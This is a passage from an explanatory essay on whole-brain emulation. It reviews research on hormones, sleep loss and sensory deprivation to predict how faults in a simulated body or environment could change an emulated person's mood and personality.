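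Some users complain that these drugs dull pleasure in general. The Daily Herald describes talk of an "Ozempic personality" and users who blame the drugs for falling out of love. Trials and records don't show this on average. *Semaglutide and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) reports on a 16-week trial of 72 people with depression. Those on semaglutide became more willing to make a physical effort for a reward, according to the Australian Science Media Centre's *It can help weight loss and ward off disease*. A Swedish study of 95,490 people with depression or anxiety linked semaglutide to a 42 percent lower risk of their illness getting worse, according to epocrates' *GLP‑1 therapy may protect mental health in diabetes with depression or anxiety* (2026). However, doctors may have prescribed it to patients who were already doing better. These results are also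 averages, so a minority of users may still feel less pleasure.

### The same hormones in different brains

Experiments on premenstrual disorders show how much people can differ in their response to hormones. Some women become irritable, sad or anxious in the second half of each menstrual cycle and recover within a few days of their period starting. Doctors call the severe form premenstrual dysphoric disorder, or PMDD. *Steroid Hormone Sensitivity in Reproductive Mood Disorders* reports that researchers have found no consistent abnormality in these women's hormone levels.

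Schmidt, Nieman and colleagues (1998), in *Differential behavioral effects of gonadal steroids in women*, tested whether normal hormones could still cause premenstrual syndrome. They gave ten women with the syndrome leuprolide, a drug that shuts down the ovaries, and their symptoms fell compared with those of ten women given a placebo. While the ovaries were still shut down, the researchers gave back estradiol and progesterone separately, for four weeks each, without telling the women or their assessors which hormone the women were getting. The symptoms returned. Mood did not change in fifteen women with no history of the syndrome who went through the same procedure, or in five women with the syndrome who got a placebo in place of the hormones.

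Wei, Wakim and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Effects of Ovarian Steroids in Women*, repeated the experiment with 41 women with PMDD and 76 without. Psychiatric News' *Response to Hormonal Suppression, Hormonal Add-Back Distinguishes Women With PMDD* reports the results. Leuprolide relieved the mood symptoms of 34 of the 41 women with PMDD. When the researchers restored the hormones, symptoms returned in 13 of these women on both hormones, in 7 only on progesterone and in 4 only on estradiol, while the other 10 had no recurrence. The 76 comparison women again reported no change.

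In the earlier equation for irritability, h stood for a bodily signal and k for how strongly the brain responds to it. These women had the same h but very different k. An emulation should inherit its k from the original brain, but only if the model includes the receptors and genes that determine k, which a map of the wiring would not show. Differences in sensitivity also limit what testing can prove, because a hormone setting that causes no trouble in 76 emulated people could still make the next one miserable.

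Men show a similar mixture. Doctors treat prostate cancer with leuprolide and similar drugs, which reduce testosterone to almost nothing, and most men who take them lose much of their sexual desire. Depression is less predictable. In 2016 Kevin Dinh and colleagues analysed the records of 78,552 older American men with prostate cancer and found that 7.1 percent of those on such treatment were diagnosed with depression within three years, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. More serious cancer among the treated men might explain part of that gap. In 2004 Schmidt's group gave leuprolide to 20 healthy men, so cancer could not have affected the results. The men's desire fell, but only a small minority became depressed.

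### A change or a level

The 1998 experiment did not establish what set off the symptoms. The women's brains might have reacted to the rise in hormones. Or the brain might have its own monthly rhythm of mood, which appears whenever hormones are above some threshold. If so, a woman on a constant dose should still have symptoms every month.

*Premenstrual Dysphoric Disorder Symptoms Following Ovarian Suppression* (Schmidt, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) tested this by keeping hormone levels raised for longer. Of 20 women with PMDD who took leuprolide for two or three months, 14 recovered. Those 14 then had a month of placebo patches and suppositories, followed by three months of a constant dose of estradiol and progesterone together. Two did not take the hormones as directed, which left 12. The researchers compared each month with the last month on leuprolide alone, using a 36-point scale on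 which a score under 5 means no significant symptoms.

| Month | Change in observer's rating | Change in woman's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| First month of hormones | +4.6 | +3.8 |
| Second month of hormones | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Third month of hormones | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Symptoms rose in the first month and then went away, although hormone levels stayed high. This is evidence that the change in hormone levels, rather than their monthly rhythm, triggers symptoms. Two women had symptoms again in the third month, around the time their progesterone happened to drop, which suggests that a fall can also trigger them.

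The group included only twelve women, and just seven had a clear recurrence. Everyone also received the treatments in the same order. In *Ovarian Suppression for the Treatment of Severe PMDD*, Nonacs writes that shutting down the ovaries helps only about half of the women who try it, which is surprising if changing hormones are the whole cause.

The result may mean that a steady hormone level is harmless in itself, or that the brain needs a few weeks to get used to any new level. Schmidt and colleagues cite rodent experiments that support the second explanation. When progesterone rises or falls, neurons change the mix of subunits in their GABA-A receptors, and the animals behave anxiously. When the level holds steady, the receptors return to normal. A programmer who modelled the hormone but not this adjustment could leave the emulation with the first month's symptoms indefinitely.

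If programmers could not reproduce a woman's cycle accurately, holding her ovarian hormones constant would probably be better than giving her a cycle with abrupt jumps. Some women with PMDD might prefer constant hormones to their original cycle. The levels should match those in her blood at the time of the scan, at least at first, because starting her at any other level would itself be a sudden change.

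### Cortisol and its pulses

A constant level seems a worse choice for cortisol. The adrenal glands release it in pulses, roughly every hour or two, on top of the daily rise and fall. *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* describes experiments in which Kalafatakis and colleagues blocked healthy volunteers' own cortisol and replaced it in different patterns. When the replacement cortisol did not come in pulses, the volunteers interpreted ambiguous cues more negatively, and their accuracy in recognising emotions also changed. Scans showed changes in the connections between the amygdala, the insula and other regions that process emotion.

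One likely reason the pattern matters, even when the daily total is right, is that the brain has two kinds of cortisol receptor. One binds cortisol so tightly that it is occupied most of the time, while the other responds mainly to high levels. Suppose the second receptor responds only above a level of 10, and cortisol is at 20 for a quarter of each hour and at 4 for the rest. The average is 8. If a programmer replaced the pulses with a constant 8, the total would be right, but this receptor would never respond. According to *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency*, the pulses allow it to switch genes on in short bursts and then stop promptly.

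These experiments were small and short, and a bias in reading faces is a much smaller change than becoming a gloomy person. People with failed adrenal glands take cortisol tablets for decades, usually two or three times a day, so their cortisol rises in a few large waves instead of many small pulses. Many complain of fatigue, but most lead ordinary lives.

### From moods to traits

None of the trials described so far gave people a general personality test before and after treatment. Some longer studies come closer.

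In a trial that lasted up to four years, Carey Gleason and colleagues (2015) gave 693 women who had recently gone through menopause oestrogen pills, an estradiol patch or a placebo. Women on the pills had fewer symptoms of depression than those on placebo (an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations) and somewhat less anxiety (0.26). The patch made no difference. The questionnaires measured mood, so the trial cannot show whether any trait changed, although friends could come to see a lift in mood that lasts four years as part of someone's character.

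Cushing's disease provides a more direct test. A small tumour in the pituitary gland makes the adrenals release too much cortisol, often for years, and many patients become depressed or irritable. In 2010 Jitske Tiemensma and colleagues examined 51 patients who had been free of the disease for an average of 11 years. They were still more apathetic, anxious and irritable than healthy people of the same age and sex, and scored higher on a measure of troublesome personality traits. Nobody had tested these patients before they fell ill, and surgery or lasting hormone problems may have contributed. Even so, this is some of the best human evidence that a hormone fault can change a person in ways that outlast its repair, which is what we would expect if wrong signals retrain the mind.

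Small errors seem to matter much less than the severe thyroid deficiencies described earlier. In 2018 Mary Samuels and colleagues adjusted the doses of 138 people taking thyroid hormone, so that some had slightly too little. After six months, the groups did not differ in mood, memory or quality of life. The patients could not tell whether their dose had gone up or down, but they preferred the dose they believed was higher. Emulated people might likewise ask for changes to their hormones because of what they had heard about the settings.

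### The warning from oxytocin

Research on oxytocin shows how wrong early findings about hormones and character can be. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues sprayed oxytocin into people's noses and had them play a trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* explains the game, in which an investor sends some money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Investors who had taken oxytocin sent more. Hundreds of papers followed, and the press began to call oxytocin a trust hormone.

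By 2015, six studies had failed to repeat the finding that oxytocin increases trust, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* A large replication that included one of the original researchers, with its analysis fixed in advance, later found no general effect on trust. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat a different test, which measured trust by how firmly people sealed an envelope containing their private answers. These attempts ruled out the large effect first reported, but not a small one.

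Small studies are prone to this mistake. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to be at least about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, any study of this size that finds a significant increase will exaggerate it at least fivefold, and journals are more likely to publish that study than the ones that found nothing. *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research* recommends that researchers register their predictions and analyses before collecting data.

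By this standard, the finding that sensitivity to ovarian hormones differs between women is well supported, because it held up in a much larger group, although many of the same researchers ran both studies. The claim that a change in hormone levels matters more than the level itself is based on data from 12 women. It needs larger studies, as do the findings on cortisol pulses and the leptin scans.

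Oxytocin may also be less of a problem for a body simulation than people might expect from its reputation. Neurons in the hypothalamus make it and release it directly into the brain, and little of the oxytocin in the blood gets back into the brain. An accurate brain emulation would therefore produce most of its own.

### What each fault would probably do

The table gives predictions for an emulated adult whose brain model responds to hormones correctly.

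| Fault | Expected effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin missing | Constant hunger, and most food appealing even after a meal | High |
| Testosterone missing in a man | Much less sexual desire; depression in a minority | High for desire, moderate for mood |
| Thyroid hormone missing | Slowness, poor memory and low mood within weeks | High |
| Thyroid hormone slightly low | Little or nothing | Fairly high |
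| GLP-1 frozen at a high level | Less appetite, and less craving for alcohol in heavy drinkers | Fairly high |
| Ovarian hormones frozen at their usual level | Little change in most women; relief for some with PMDD | Moderate |
| Cortisol frozen at its average | A more negative reading of ambiguous situations | Low |
| Ovarian hormones distorted by sudden jumps | Weeks of irritability and sadness in sensitive women | Moderate |
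| Cortisol far too high for years | Depression and irritability, some of which might remain after repair | Moderate |

Predictions are less certain for effects that outlast the fault, because few studies have tested the same people's traits before, during and after a hormonal change. They are also less certain for several faults at once, because hormones affect each other's release. A programmer who held one hormone's level fixed while the rest responded normally could create combinations that no living body produces.

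People whose pituitary gland has failed are perhaps the nearest human comparison. The pituitary controls the thyroid, the adrenals and the ovaries or testes, so these patients may have to replace several hormones with tablets, patches or injections. Few of the natural hormone pulses remain, and patients must take extra cortisol when they are ill because the body no longer makes it on demand. Many go back to their jobs and families, though tiredness and lower well-being are common. An emulation with a complete but crude set of hormones might do about as well.

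## Could an emulated mind go without sleep?

Sleep depends mainly on the brain, so a faithful copy of a brain would probably need it too. People who take tablets to replace missing hormones still sleep every night. Programmers would have a reason to remove the need, since an emulation that never slept would gain about a third of every day.

The designers of an emulated mind could alter its feeling of sleepiness, the daily clock that makes people sleepier at some hours than others, or what sleep does for the brain. Removing one does not remove the others. For example, a pill can keep a lorry driver feeling alert all night without replacing what sleep would have done for the brain.

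### Pressure and rhythm

Most sleep researchers use a model that the pharmacologist Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. In this model, the pressure to sleep, called process S, builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. A daily rhythm, process C, makes sleep easier at night and harder by day. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) recalls that process S came from recordings of slow waves, the large swings in the brain's electrical activity during deep sleep. These waves are strongest early in the night, fade exponentially, and are stronger after a night without sleep.

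*Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* describes how modellers turn this into equations. On a scale from 0 to 1, with t in hours and S₀ as the starting pressure:

awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

The two time constants are the ones Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély used in 1984. For a woman who sleeps eight hours a night, S is about 0.09 when she wakes and 0.62 at bedtime. If she stays up all night and all the next day, S reaches 0.90, but eight hours of sleep then bring it down to 0.13, close to her usual 0.09. Process C explains why she would probably feel worse at 5 a.m. during the sleepless night than at 10 a.m., although S is higher at 10.

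Animal experiments show that the need for sleep can build up without a working body clock. *The Influence of Circadian Rhythms on Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Effects* reports that rats still had stronger slow waves after a long time awake, even though researchers had destroyed their clock. *Postoperative cognitive dysfunction* reports that monkeys lost their daily rhythm after the same operation and slept more in total, apparently because the clock helps to keep them awake during the day. A programmer who deleted the clock to save time might therefore get an emulation that sleeps more.

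An emulation could also lose its sleepiness by accident. Working neurons break down a fuel molecule called ATP. One of the products, adenosine, builds up during the day and inhibits the circuits that keep the brain awake. Coffee works mainly by blocking adenosine's receptors. Simulated neurons burn no fuel, so their adenosine would not rise unless programmers wrote a rule to raise it. If they left it at the level recorded in a morning scan, the emulated woman might feel all day as if she had just had coffee.

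The two-process model is a simplification. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews 40 years of human experiments and finds some results that support it and others that contradict it. *Basic chronobiology* describes one refinement, in which sleep pressure rises and falls separately in different parts of the cortex. A single number for tiredness would then be too crude for an emulation that had spent all day on one kind of work.

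### What sleep does to synapses

People remember more of what they have learned if they sleep afterwards. The usual explanation is a process called consolidation, in which the hippocampus replays the new experiences it has recorded during sleep, and the cortex gradually strengthens its own connections until it can recall those experiences without the hippocampus.

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed, in their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, that learning during the day strengthens synapses throughout the brain and that sleep mostly weakens them again. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* lists four benefits that Tononi and Cirelli expect from this weakening: the brain saves energy, its signals stand out better from noise, its synapses can still strengthen with new learning, and its neurons do not become overexcited.

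Weakening could also help memory, if it is selective. Suppose a synapse that stores a new colleague's name has a strength of 10, and one that carries only noise has a strength of 2. Halving both leaves the first five times as strong as the second, while subtracting 1 from each makes it nine times as strong. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* presents a computer model of this kind, in which synapses compete during sleep and the brain keeps the useful ones.

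Some direct evidence comes from a 2017 study in which Luisa de Vivo and colleagues measured 6,920 synapses in the cortex of mice and found that the area of contact was about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after time awake. *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish* (2024) notes that many findings, but not all, fit the hypothesis. In its experiments, single neurons in young fish gained synapses while the fish were awake and lost them mainly early in the night, when sleep pressure was high. When sleep pressure was low, drug-induced sleep did not remove synapses unless the researchers also raised adenosine and blocked noradrenaline.

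Other results count against the hypothesis. *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states* found no such change in young rats. *Associative properties of structural plasticity based on firing rate homeostasis* describes work by Keith Hengen and colleagues, who recorded the same neurons in rats' visual cortex for days. The neurons returned to their usual firing rates while the rats were awake, and sleep inhibited this recovery. Marcos Frank criticised the hypothesis at length in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (2012). *Time to Be SHY?* replies that Frank confused the overall weakening of synapses with one particular mechanism, the uniform scaling that Turrigiano discovered in cultured neurons. The reply is fair, but allowing many mechanisms also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

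A 2025 modelling study, *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, suggests how both sets of results could be right. Sleep-like activity made synapses stronger when the simulated neurons followed a Hebbian rule, in which cells that fire together strengthen their connection, but weaker when they followed the reverse rule. An emulation would need the right rule, or each night of sleep might add to the build-up it should reduce.

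### Which needs would survive the scan

Sleep may help clear waste from the brain. In 2013 Lulu Xie and colleagues reported that fluid cleared waste from the brains of mice faster during sleep, but in 2024 Nicholas Franks's group found that clearance was slower during sleep. This dispute is irrelevant to an emulated mind, because simulated neurons produce no waste unless somebody simulates it.

Only part of the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis would apply to an emulated mind. A strong synapse in software is just a larger number and takes no more energy or space than a weak one. But if the copied synapses grew stronger every day and nothing weakened them, noise would still drown out signals and neurons would excite each other too much. If total strength rose by, say, 10 percent a day, it would nearly double in a week. Programmers could remove any limit on synaptic strength so that there was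 always room to learn, but this would make the overexcitation worse.

An emulated mind would also need sleep to consolidate memories, if the scan copied a hippocampus and cortex that share memories in the usual way. Without sleep, it might learn a new colleague's name in the morning and struggle to recall it a week later.

The need for sleep would therefore remain even if Tononi and Cirelli are wrong about its cause, unless all of sleep's benefits turn out to be bodily. Programmers might replace sleep, for instance by lowering synaptic strengths directly while the emulation was paused, but nobody knows which synapses they would have to weaken. Letting the emulation sleep at high speed would be easier. At 1,000 times normal speed, with the simulated body sped up to match, eight hours of sleep would take 29 seconds, so the woman would still sleep every night but lose almost no working time.

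The zebrafish experiments suggest another problem with holding adenosine at its morning level. If adenosine helps control when neurons remove synapses, the emulation might feel alert but benefit less from any sleep it did get. The evidence comes from young fish, so the idea should be tested in mammals before anyone relies on it.

### Emotion after a bad night

For personality, the most important effects of lost sleep are emotional. *Sleep loss and emotion* (Palmer, Bower and colleagues, 2024) pooled 154 experiments in which researchers kept 5,717 healthy people up all night, shortened their nights or woke them repeatedly. All three methods lowered positive mood, by 0.27 to 1.14 standard deviations, and raised anxiety, by 0.57 to 0.63. An increase of 0.6 makes the average sleep-deprived person more anxious than about 73 percent of rested people. The results for negative mood and depression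 were mixed.

Sleep loss seems to reduce people's pleasure more than it increases their distress. *The new science of sleep* cites two other pooled analyses, in which positive mood fell by 0.94 standard deviations, while negative mood rose by 0.45 and anxiety by 0.39. A sleepless emulation's friends might first notice that she no longer laughed much.

The best-known brain study of sleep loss seems to show that it strengthens emotion. In *The human emotional brain without sleep*, Yoo and colleagues (2007) studied 26 healthy students, 14 of whom had been awake for 35 hours, according to Scientific American. During brain scans, all of them looked at photographs ranging from wicker baskets to burn victims. The more gruesome pictures produced 60 percent more activity in the amygdalas of the sleepless students than in those of the other students. The sleepless students' amygdalas were also less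 closely connected to the medial prefrontal cortex, which normally helps restrain them.

Palmer and colleagues, however, found that people who had lost sleep reported less arousal in response to emotional material, by 0.20 to 0.53 standard deviations. Their analysis excluded brain scans, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Amygdala activity doesn't measure how strongly someone feels, and a tired student may react sharply to a picture of a burn but be indifferent to most other pictures. A study with 12 to 14 people per group is also likely to exaggerate an effect, as the oxytocin research did. The 60 percent figure is therefore not a good measure of how much more emotional an emulation would be.

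Deep sleep may be especially important for anxiety. In 2020 Eti Ben Simon and colleagues tested 18 young adults after a night's sleep and after a night without any. Their anxiety was about 30 percent higher after the sleepless night, and their medial prefrontal cortex was less active. After normal nights, people with stronger slow waves were less anxious the next morning. The team found a similar pattern in a second group of about 30, and an online survey of 280 people linked small nightly changes in sleep to changes in anxiety the next day. In *Impaired slow-wave sleep accounts for brain aging-related increases in anxiety* (2026), Ben Simon, Shah and colleagues extended the work to 61 healthy people over 65.

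Correlations like these could arise because calm people sleep more deeply, but an experiment on mice suggests that sleep itself can reduce anxiety. In *Anxiolytic Effect of Increased NREM Sleep after Acute Social Defeat Stress*, mice that had lost a fight slept more than usual, mostly in the non-dreaming stages, and their anxiety returned to normal. Mice that were prevented from getting the extra sleep stayed anxious. An emulation that went straight back to work after a quarrel, without sleeping, might likewise still be anxious the next day.

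It is less certain that tired people lose control of their emotions. *Bottom-Up and Cognitive Top-Down Emotion Regulation* says that sleep loss may make it harder to use distraction or to think about an upsetting event more positively. Palmer and colleagues thought there were too few good studies to pool, partly because the available ones had only shortened people's sleep and mostly tested young people. They add that researchers often fail to separate a stronger emotion from weaker control over it.

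### Feeling fine while getting worse

Programmers might remove only an emulation's tiredness, to spare it discomfort. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argues that the owners of emulated workers could easily adjust their feelings with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever feelings made the workers most productive.

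An experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) shows why this could go wrong. They had 48 healthy adults live in a laboratory. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others went three nights without any sleep. The main test was to press a button as soon as a number appeared. People on four or six hours failed to respond in time more and more often as the fortnight went on. By the end, those on four hours did about as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep. But their ratings of sleepiness rose over the first few days and then almost levelled off, so they felt only slightly sleepy when their performance was at its worst.

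The equations for process S fit people's sleepiness ratings better than their performance. For someone who sleeps four hours a night, S at bedtime rises from 0.62 to 0.76 within two days and then hardly changes. But attention kept getting worse for two weeks, so something else must have been building up that S does not describe and people could not feel. A programmer who monitored only S in an emulated mind would miss it too.

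Even an ordinary feeling of sleepiness is therefore a poor guide to how badly someone needs sleep. Without it, the emulated woman would have no warning. She might work for days, feel fresh and blame her mistakes on bad luck. In 2011 Vladyslav Vyazovskiy and colleagues found that in rats kept awake for hours, small groups of neurons in the cortex briefly went silent, as they do in deep sleep, while the animals were active. When this happened in the motor cortex just before a rat reached for a sugar pellet, the rat was more likely to miss. An emulation that could not feel tired might still have these lapses.

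Programmers would have better ways to check than asking her. They could give her the button test every day, or measure the strength of her synapses directly.

Some people doubt that short nights do much harm. *theses on sleep*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the evidence is weaker than sleep scientists suggest and that people can probably adapt to less sleep. *Consecutive Nights of Moderate Sleep Loss Does Not Affect Mood* (Harous, Roach and colleagues, 2021) found no change in the mood of healthy young men. By contrast, *Association of sleep quality and sleep duration with anxiety symptoms* cites a study in which four consecutive short nights raised average anxiety from 36 to 47 on a standard questionnaire. The sceptics may be right about mood after mild sleep loss. But Van Dongen's volunteers also felt that they had largely adapted, so a person's own impression of having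 adapted is weak evidence.

### Days without sleep

Researchers used to run experiments that kept people awake for a week, which nobody would allow now. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies of a total of 760 healthy people who had gone without sleep for one to eleven nights.

The symptoms appeared in much the same order each time. Within 24 to 48 hours, people became anxious and irritable, felt detached from themselves and saw things change size or move. Complex hallucinations and confused thinking followed after 48 to 90 hours, and delusions after about 72. One man became convinced that the other participants were going to stab him with a penknife. Another wondered if he "might be somebody else" and had to ask his friends.

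The review has weaknesses, since nearly 90 percent of the participants were men, many of them soldiers, and a few were taking part in radio stunts where the audience expected something strange. The proportion who had changes in perception also varied widely, from all 27 students in one study to only 11 percent of 350 soldiers who stayed awake for up to 112 hours. Some emulated people might therefore go days without symptoms, while others might become paranoid in the same time.

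Sleep loss can kill rats and fruit flies sooner than starvation, according to *A review of sleep deprivation studies evaluating the brain transcriptome*. If they die because their bodies fail, an emulation whose programmers had removed its ability to fall asleep could stay awake past the point where any animal would have collapsed. Nobody knows what its mind would be like by then.

Most people recover quickly from sleep loss. *Emotion, emotion regulation and sleep* notes that both deep sleep and dreaming sleep increase on the nights after deprivation. Randy Gardner, a teenager who stayed awake for 11 days in 1964, slept for about 14 hours and seemed well afterwards, though he had made up only a fraction of the sleep he had missed. But Waters and colleagues found that normal sleep ended the psychotic symptoms in many cases but not all. Recovering from repeated short nights may also take longer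 than recovering from one long stretch awake. In 2003 Gregory Belenky and colleagues restricted people's sleep for a week, and three nights of eight hours did not bring their reactions back to normal.

These recoveries suggest that a sleepless emulation's gloom or suspicion would usually be a temporary state rather than a new trait. But the longest experiments lasted only days, and a woman who believed for a year that her colleagues were plotting against her would have lost friends and formed habits that one good night's sleep could not undo.

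### People who need less

A few people seem to thrive on about six hours of sleep a night all their lives. Knowable Magazine reports that the geneticists Ying-Hui Fu and Louis Ptáček traced this in one family to a mutation in the gene DEC2. Mice with the same mutation also slept less. The gene helps control orexin, a brain hormone that keeps animals awake. Fu thinks these people get the same benefits from sleep in less time.

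If that is right, an emulation might do the same if its chemistry were changed. Mutations in DEC2 may not be enough, though. In 2022 Michael Weedon and colleagues looked for reported short-sleep mutations in several genes among 191,929 people, and found that the ones they could test were not linked to extremely short sleep. The original families may have had other genes that helped them sleep less.

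The change might also affect temperament. Fu and the neurologist Chris Jones noticed that many short sleepers were ambitious, outgoing and very positive, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Livelier short sleepers may have been more likely to come to researchers' attention, and two extra waking hours a day may leave more time for ambitious projects. But orexin also affects arousal and the pursuit of rewards, so a programmer who changed it to reduce sleep by two hours might also make a quiet person restless.

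### Starting again from a rested copy

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a way to avoid tiredness without altering the brain. An employer saves an emulation's state after it has slept well, starts a copy from that state for each job, and deletes the copy when the job is done. Hanson expects most emulated workers to be temporary copies like these, which he calls spurs. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a surgeon. When she starts to tire, she finishes the operation, and a copy who has just woken up takes the next patient.

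Hanson, quoted in Slate Star Codex, estimates that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it by 1 percent a minute. Many tasks would therefore take about an hour, though Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* says a spur, or short-lived copy, would last a couple of hours. On Hanson's figures, an ordinary emulation that slept eight hours and took a six-minute break after each hour of work would work about 14.5 hours a day. A series of fresh copies could work all 24, about 65 percent more. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects output to rise severalfold, because an employer could save the emulation at its best moment and so avoid boredom and distraction as well.

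The saved state would have to include the simulated body, or the rested brain would wake up with evening hormone levels. Apart from that, this is the most convincing proposal for emulations that do not get tired, because each copy starts with a brain that really has slept.

Resetting a copy to an earlier saved state erases what it has learned since then. A surgeon who discovers a better way to close a wound at ten o'clock and is reset at eleven no longer knows it. Shulman suggests saving a new state after the emulation has learned what it needs, but that state would come from a brain that had been awake for longer and had not yet consolidated what it learned. If Tononi and Cirelli are right, the stronger synapses that hold the new knowledge are also part of what makes sleep necessary, so an employer could not keep the knowledge without also keeping some of the need for sleep.

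One copy could sleep, however. Suppose a thousand copies of a surgeon work for an hour, and the hospital then deletes all but the one who learned the most. She sleeps, with her emulation sped up if necessary, and the hospital makes the next thousand copies from her. Sleep consolidates what she learned, as it would on a normal night. What the other 999 learned is lost, because nobody knows how to merge the learning of separate copies of a brain.

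Restarting would also protect a personality from slow change. Shulman argues that copies that agree to be deleted after a short time cannot drift from their original values. A faulty body simulation could also hardly retrain a mind that existed for only an hour. But every copy would keep the surgeon's mood from the morning of the scan. If she had argued with her sister the night before, each copy would start work angry and be deleted before it could make up with her.

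## Sensory deprivation and long stays in virtual reality

A copy that existed for an hour could tolerate almost any surroundings, but an emulation that lived for years would care a lot about what it could see, hear, smell and touch. Early emulations would probably get an environment good enough to act in, perhaps with blurry faces and tasteless food. Two kinds of experiment suggest how a person might react to such a place. In one, researchers remove most of what people can sense or make it monotonous. In the other, they replace sight and hearing with a virtual world.

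### The McGill cubicle

In the early 1950s William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott, of McGill University in Montreal, offered male students $20 a day to lie on a bed and do nothing. The 22 volunteers could stay as long as they liked, and got up only to eat and use the toilet. They wore translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited what their hands could feel. A foam pillow and the hum of fans masked most sounds. Light and sound still reached the brain, but hardly changed.

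The pay was more than twice what the students could usually earn, but few stayed beyond two or three days. They slept at first, then grew restless and sang, whistled or talked to themselves. Many found that they could not think about anything for long, and they did worse than other students on tests such as mental arithmetic and word puzzles.

They also saw things that were not there. Of 14 students who described this in detail, all noticed at least a change in brightness, 13 saw dots or lines, and 11 saw patterns like wallpaper. Seven saw separate figures, and three saw whole scenes, such as squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks on their shoulders. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes one student who felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm, and two who felt that they had a second body lying beside them. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students left the room,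 but headaches, clumsy handwriting and trouble studying sometimes lasted another 24 hours.

The McGill group also played the students recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real. The isolated students' opinions changed more than those of students who heard the talks in ordinary surroundings, and a few said they were afraid of ghosts for some time afterwards. If this result is reliable, whoever chose what a bored emulation listened to could have a good deal of influence over its beliefs.

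A brain that receives too little sensory input may start to produce experiences of its own. Doane (1955), a doctoral student in the McGill group, began a thesis on the subject with the phantom limb, the missing arm or leg that an amputee still feels. Such experiences may come from amplified neural noise, as ringing in the ears may.

An emulation could end up in conditions like those in the McGill cubicle by accident. Suppose a woman's emulated brain runs at 1,000 times normal speed and the program that supplies her surroundings crashes, leaving her with one unchanging picture and one steady tone. If the programmers take five minutes to restart it and forget to pause her, she will experience about three and a half days of this, longer than most of the students could stand.

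### The panic button

Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, contrasts the marked disturbances at McGill with results from Princeton, where isolation caused almost none. The Princeton volunteers lay in a dark, silent room, whereas the McGill students had constant light and noise. Some evidence suggests that unchanging input causes more hallucinations than darkness and silence do, so a sense stuck on one signal may be more disturbing than a missing one. But the results may also have differed because the volunteers expected different things to happen.

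In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested whether expectation alone could produce symptoms of sensory deprivation. They left 20 men, one at a time, in an ordinary well-lit room for four hours with a desk, a snack and some sums to do, without restricting their senses. For half of the men, an experimenter in a white coat first took a medical history, asked them to sign a release form, and pointed out a panic button and a tray of emergency drugs. The other half were told they were a comparison group for a study of sensory deprivation, and saw no button or tray. The men with the panic button did worse on several tests and reported more odd perceptions, restlessness and trouble concentrating.

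Expectation can therefore produce many of the symptoms of sensory deprivation, but it probably did not produce all of them at McGill. The first students there had no famous earlier results to shape their expectations, and their visions puzzled the researchers. Spending four uneasy hours in a normal room is also very different from wearing goggles for three days.

Later experiments have the same problem in a milder form. *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (Mind Hacks, 2009) describes one in which people reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after 15 minutes of deprivation. People who tended to hallucinate in everyday life were affected most. Everyone had a panic button, so the button alone cannot explain why this group was affected more, but people prone to hallucinations might also be more suggestible.

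A blindfold study provides better evidence that sensory deprivation really causes hallucinations. In 2004 Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded 13 people for 96 hours, and ten of them hallucinated, seeing anything from flashes to faces and landscapes. The volunteers could still talk, listen to music and walk about. An emulation with good hearing and touch but no working vision might likewise hallucinate while its mood and thinking stayed much the same.

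Expectation would be a particular problem for the first emulated people, who would have read predictions that uploads go mad. A programmer who began by showing the woman an emergency shutdown button and a list of psychiatric symptoms might cause some of those symptoms even if the simulation was good. Programmers could test for this with Orne and Scheibe's method by giving two copies of the same person identical surroundings but different warnings. They could then attribute to the surroundings only the symptoms that both copies had.

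### An hour in salt water

Flotation is a form of sensory deprivation that people now pay for. A person lies in a dark, quiet pool with enough Epsom salt in the water to keep them afloat. The water is close to skin temperature, so after a while it is hard to feel where the body ends. Flotation removes more sensation than the McGill goggles and cuffs did, yet most people find it pleasant.

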